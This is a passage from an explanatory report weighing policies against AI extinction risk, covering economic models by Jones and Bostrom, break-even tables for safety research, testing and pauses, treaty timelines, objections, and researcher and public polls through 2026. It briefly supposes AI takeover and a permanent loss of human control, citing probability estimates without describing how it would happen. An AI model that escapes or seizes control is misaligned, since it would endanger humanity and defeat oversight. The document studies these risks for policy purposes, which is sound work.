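| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and the death rate halves |
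|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

A 0.4% risk is acceptable in every case. A 10% risk is acceptable only if extra consumption keeps much of its value or AI saves lives. A 5% risk is almost exactly at the cutoff for γ = 2 if AI speeds up growth but doesn't save lives. Saving lives makes such a difference because the ceiling on well-being limits the benefit of more consumption but not of a longer life. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that very little extinction risk is acceptable when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

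Jones compares using AI with never using it, so his limits don't show whether to wait a few years. He acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, by Tom Houlden, adds safety progress during a pause to Jones's model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was optimal under some assumptions.

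Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. These people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. He assumes that if they survive its launch, medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, they gain life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

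Few people would take that bet, and Bostrom acknowledges that most people value an extra decade less when they already expect a very long life. He also notes that the probability could be read as the share of humanity that dies. The same arithmetic would then justify killing about 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years.

Bostrom's result for waiting is more useful. During a delay, some people die whom AI could have saved, but researchers may make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. By his formula, a one-year delay at a 5% risk is worthwhile if the risk falls to about 2.7%. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76% of humanity a year. That rate is better for judging a short delay, and with it the risk would only have to fall to 4.3%.

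The table shows the share of the risk that each policy must remove to break even. The research figures are based on the value of American lives. The figures for delay are based on years of life at the current death rate and on the assumption that AI would otherwise end ageing at once.

| Policy | 0.4% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of safety research | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
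| Testing that delays AI by a month | 14% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| One-year pause | Impossible | 13% | 6% |

A 0.4% chance of extinction would justify a pause of at most about seven months, even if the pause removed all the danger. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and easily as they can. If a takeover meant extinction, a one-year pause would only have to remove about 0.6% of that risk to be justified.

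These figures favour speed in some ways. AI might take decades to cure ageing, or never do it, and fewer people would then die because of a delay. The figures also leave out future generations, who would lose little from a short delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, though he cites his own earlier argument that counting them could justify very long delays.

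His more detailed models usually favour a pause of months or a few years after AGI exists but before its full release, when researchers can study the real system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

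A pause also has to stop AI development rather than move it elsewhere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company has a reason to keep going whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. The leading company could stop alone and use its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom thinks that lead is only a few months. A national ban could push development abroad or into military programmes. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could also advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

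At a 5% risk, a one-year pause is worthwhile if the main competitors join, researchers use the time to cut that risk by at least an eighth, and development can restart safely. At a 10% risk, researchers would need to cut it by only about a sixteenth.

### If AGI comes in 2036 rather than 2060

Laws and treaties can take most of a decade. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. If the United States and China began talks on a pause now and took nine years, the agreement would take effect in late 2035.

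If AGI arrives in 2060, research should come first. Universities would have time to train a new generation of safety researchers, and governments could learn what AGI will look like before writing detailed rules. A pause in 2026 would achieve little, because nobody could yet study the dangerous systems. It might also make people who thought it had been pointless less willing to pause again.

If AGI arrives in 2036, governments should start immediately on a testing law and an agreement on how to pause, because both take years. Research that pays off within a few years would still be valuable, but new doctoral programmes would produce few experienced researchers in time. Slowing AI development also becomes more attractive, because it would give people more time to finish the other work. Christiano argues that we should probably slow down now until we have the security, governance and risk management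 needed to stop later.

Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A treaty that is ready 25 years early wastes some diplomatic effort, but one that is a year late may be useless, so even LEAP's 10–15% chance of AGI by 2036 is a good reason to begin negotiating. That chance is a much weaker reason to stop development, because a mistaken pause delays AI's benefits for everyone.

Toby Ord, who thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away, believes a US–China treaty on superintelligence is possible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Foreign policy specialists are less hopeful about institutions in general. The American think tank CFR surveyed 350 of them about the period to 2035. More than 80% expected a patchwork of AI rules, and only 5% expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up.

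### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI already does and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports both complaints and quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of immediate harm or a source of benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The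 University of Zurich, where both researchers work, describes this as the first systematic evidence that people remain aware of present threats despite apocalyptic warnings.

*Existential risk narratives* measures what people worry about after reading headlines, but grants and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry isn't. A legislature could still spend a session on superintelligence and neglect discrimination by hiring software. How much these concerns compete depends on the policy. Incident reporting and access for independent testers would help with both, while a ban on superintelligence would do little for someone a faulty algorithm has already rejected for a job. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should assume claims that one AI worry distracts from another are false unless shown otherwise, which goes further than three experiments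 can support.

Warning about extinction may be a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. That is a reason to describe a policy differently, but it is not evidence about whether the policy would reduce the risk.

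### Is five percent a Pascal's wager?

Pascal argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs anything finite a person gives up by believing in God. Critics of extinction estimates see the same trick in them, because a large enough disaster, however unlikely, can make any sacrifice look worthwhile.

But people routinely insure their homes against losses much less likely than 5%. The calculations for research, testing and a one-year pause also count only people already alive. The Pascal objection has more force against arguments that rest on trillions of future lives. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can defend even a 0.4% estimate, but that is a separate objection about the quality of the evidence.

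A traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who punishes people for believing, so the wager doesn't show which way to bet. Similarly, a policy meant to reduce the risk of extinction might increase it. This is a bigger worry for a badly designed pause than for most safety research. A higher estimate of the risk makes the worry more serious, because there is more to lose if the policy backfires.

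### Would resilience work better than restriction?

Another objection is that governments should prepare society to withstand dangerous AI instead of trying to hold AI back. Secure software, rapid vaccine production and backup power would help no matter who built the AI, even if it was a company in a country that rejected a treaty. They would also be useful if the risk of extinction turned out to be negligible, so they appeal to people who distrust the estimates.

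Resilience is likely to work best against the smaller disasters that most forecasters expect, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It may not stop a superintelligence that can find weaknesses faster than people can repair them. Vaccines would not prevent a permanent loss of human control, which is part of what ESPAI's respondents estimated.

Restriction can support resilience by giving society more time to prepare. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies may have to pace AI development "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden", as Axios reported. Resilience could replace restriction only if defences improve at least as fast as AI does when its development isn't slowed.

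### What researchers and the public want

In the 2024 ESPAI round, 34% of respondents preferred faster AI progress, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, while 72% wanted more safety research. In the same round, 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. If the people who answered the questions about pace and risk were similar, at least 17% saw that much danger but didn't want to slow down. They may think that a slowdown would fail, or that AI's benefits are worth the risk.

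Results from other surveys differ, partly because their questions differ. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey of researchers in which four in ten said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. Someone who rejects maximum speed might still be happy with the current pace.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The summary doesn't name the survey. It may be the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from early October, in which Playtech says almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. If so, the majority would also have to include researchers who wanted to stop development altogether, and the margin of error would be about ten points even if the sample was random. The Cybernews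 poll also followed a summer of incidents and warnings, so its results could differ from ESPAI's December 2024 results because of new events as well as different respondents.

Some researchers want a slowdown without expecting AI to be bad for humanity. In the Cybernews poll, 29% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative, and 48.5% expected it to be good. The share who wanted to slow down was about ten points higher than the share who expected a negative effect.

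The Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute, asked 111 national security specialists a question closer to the one a government faces. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* describes the survey, and its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was already high enough that they would question pushing on to maintain American leadership. The specialists answered before the summer's incidents.

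The American public is more clearly in favour of slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 55% of 1,277 US adults thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. They prioritised safe development over staying ahead of other countries by 73% to 23%. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports that in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults later that month, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it to go faster.

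Support for a pause is lower when the question mentions what people would give up. In September, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries whether to pause development of more powerful AI to reduce the risks or continue it for significant benefits. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose a pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Among 2024 Trump voters, 44% chose a pause and 40% chose to continue. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that majorities in several of the countries would accept falling behind other countries for a safer approach.

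A stricter proposal got more support in another poll. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new regulator sets safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The poll's wording probably explains part of the higher support, so the result doesn't show that Americans prefer a permanent ban to a temporary pause.

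### What governments had adopted by late 2026

The United States had chosen voluntary testing. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them, according to Transformer. TVW reports that developers let American intelligence agencies examine models before release, and that Trump has signed orders to limit regulation by the states. In November, Mother Jones wrote that requirements for independent audits were still being worked out through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress.

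The European Union already had its AI Act. In September 2026 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. She invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support that approach, and announced plans to work with other countries on testing models and on early warning.
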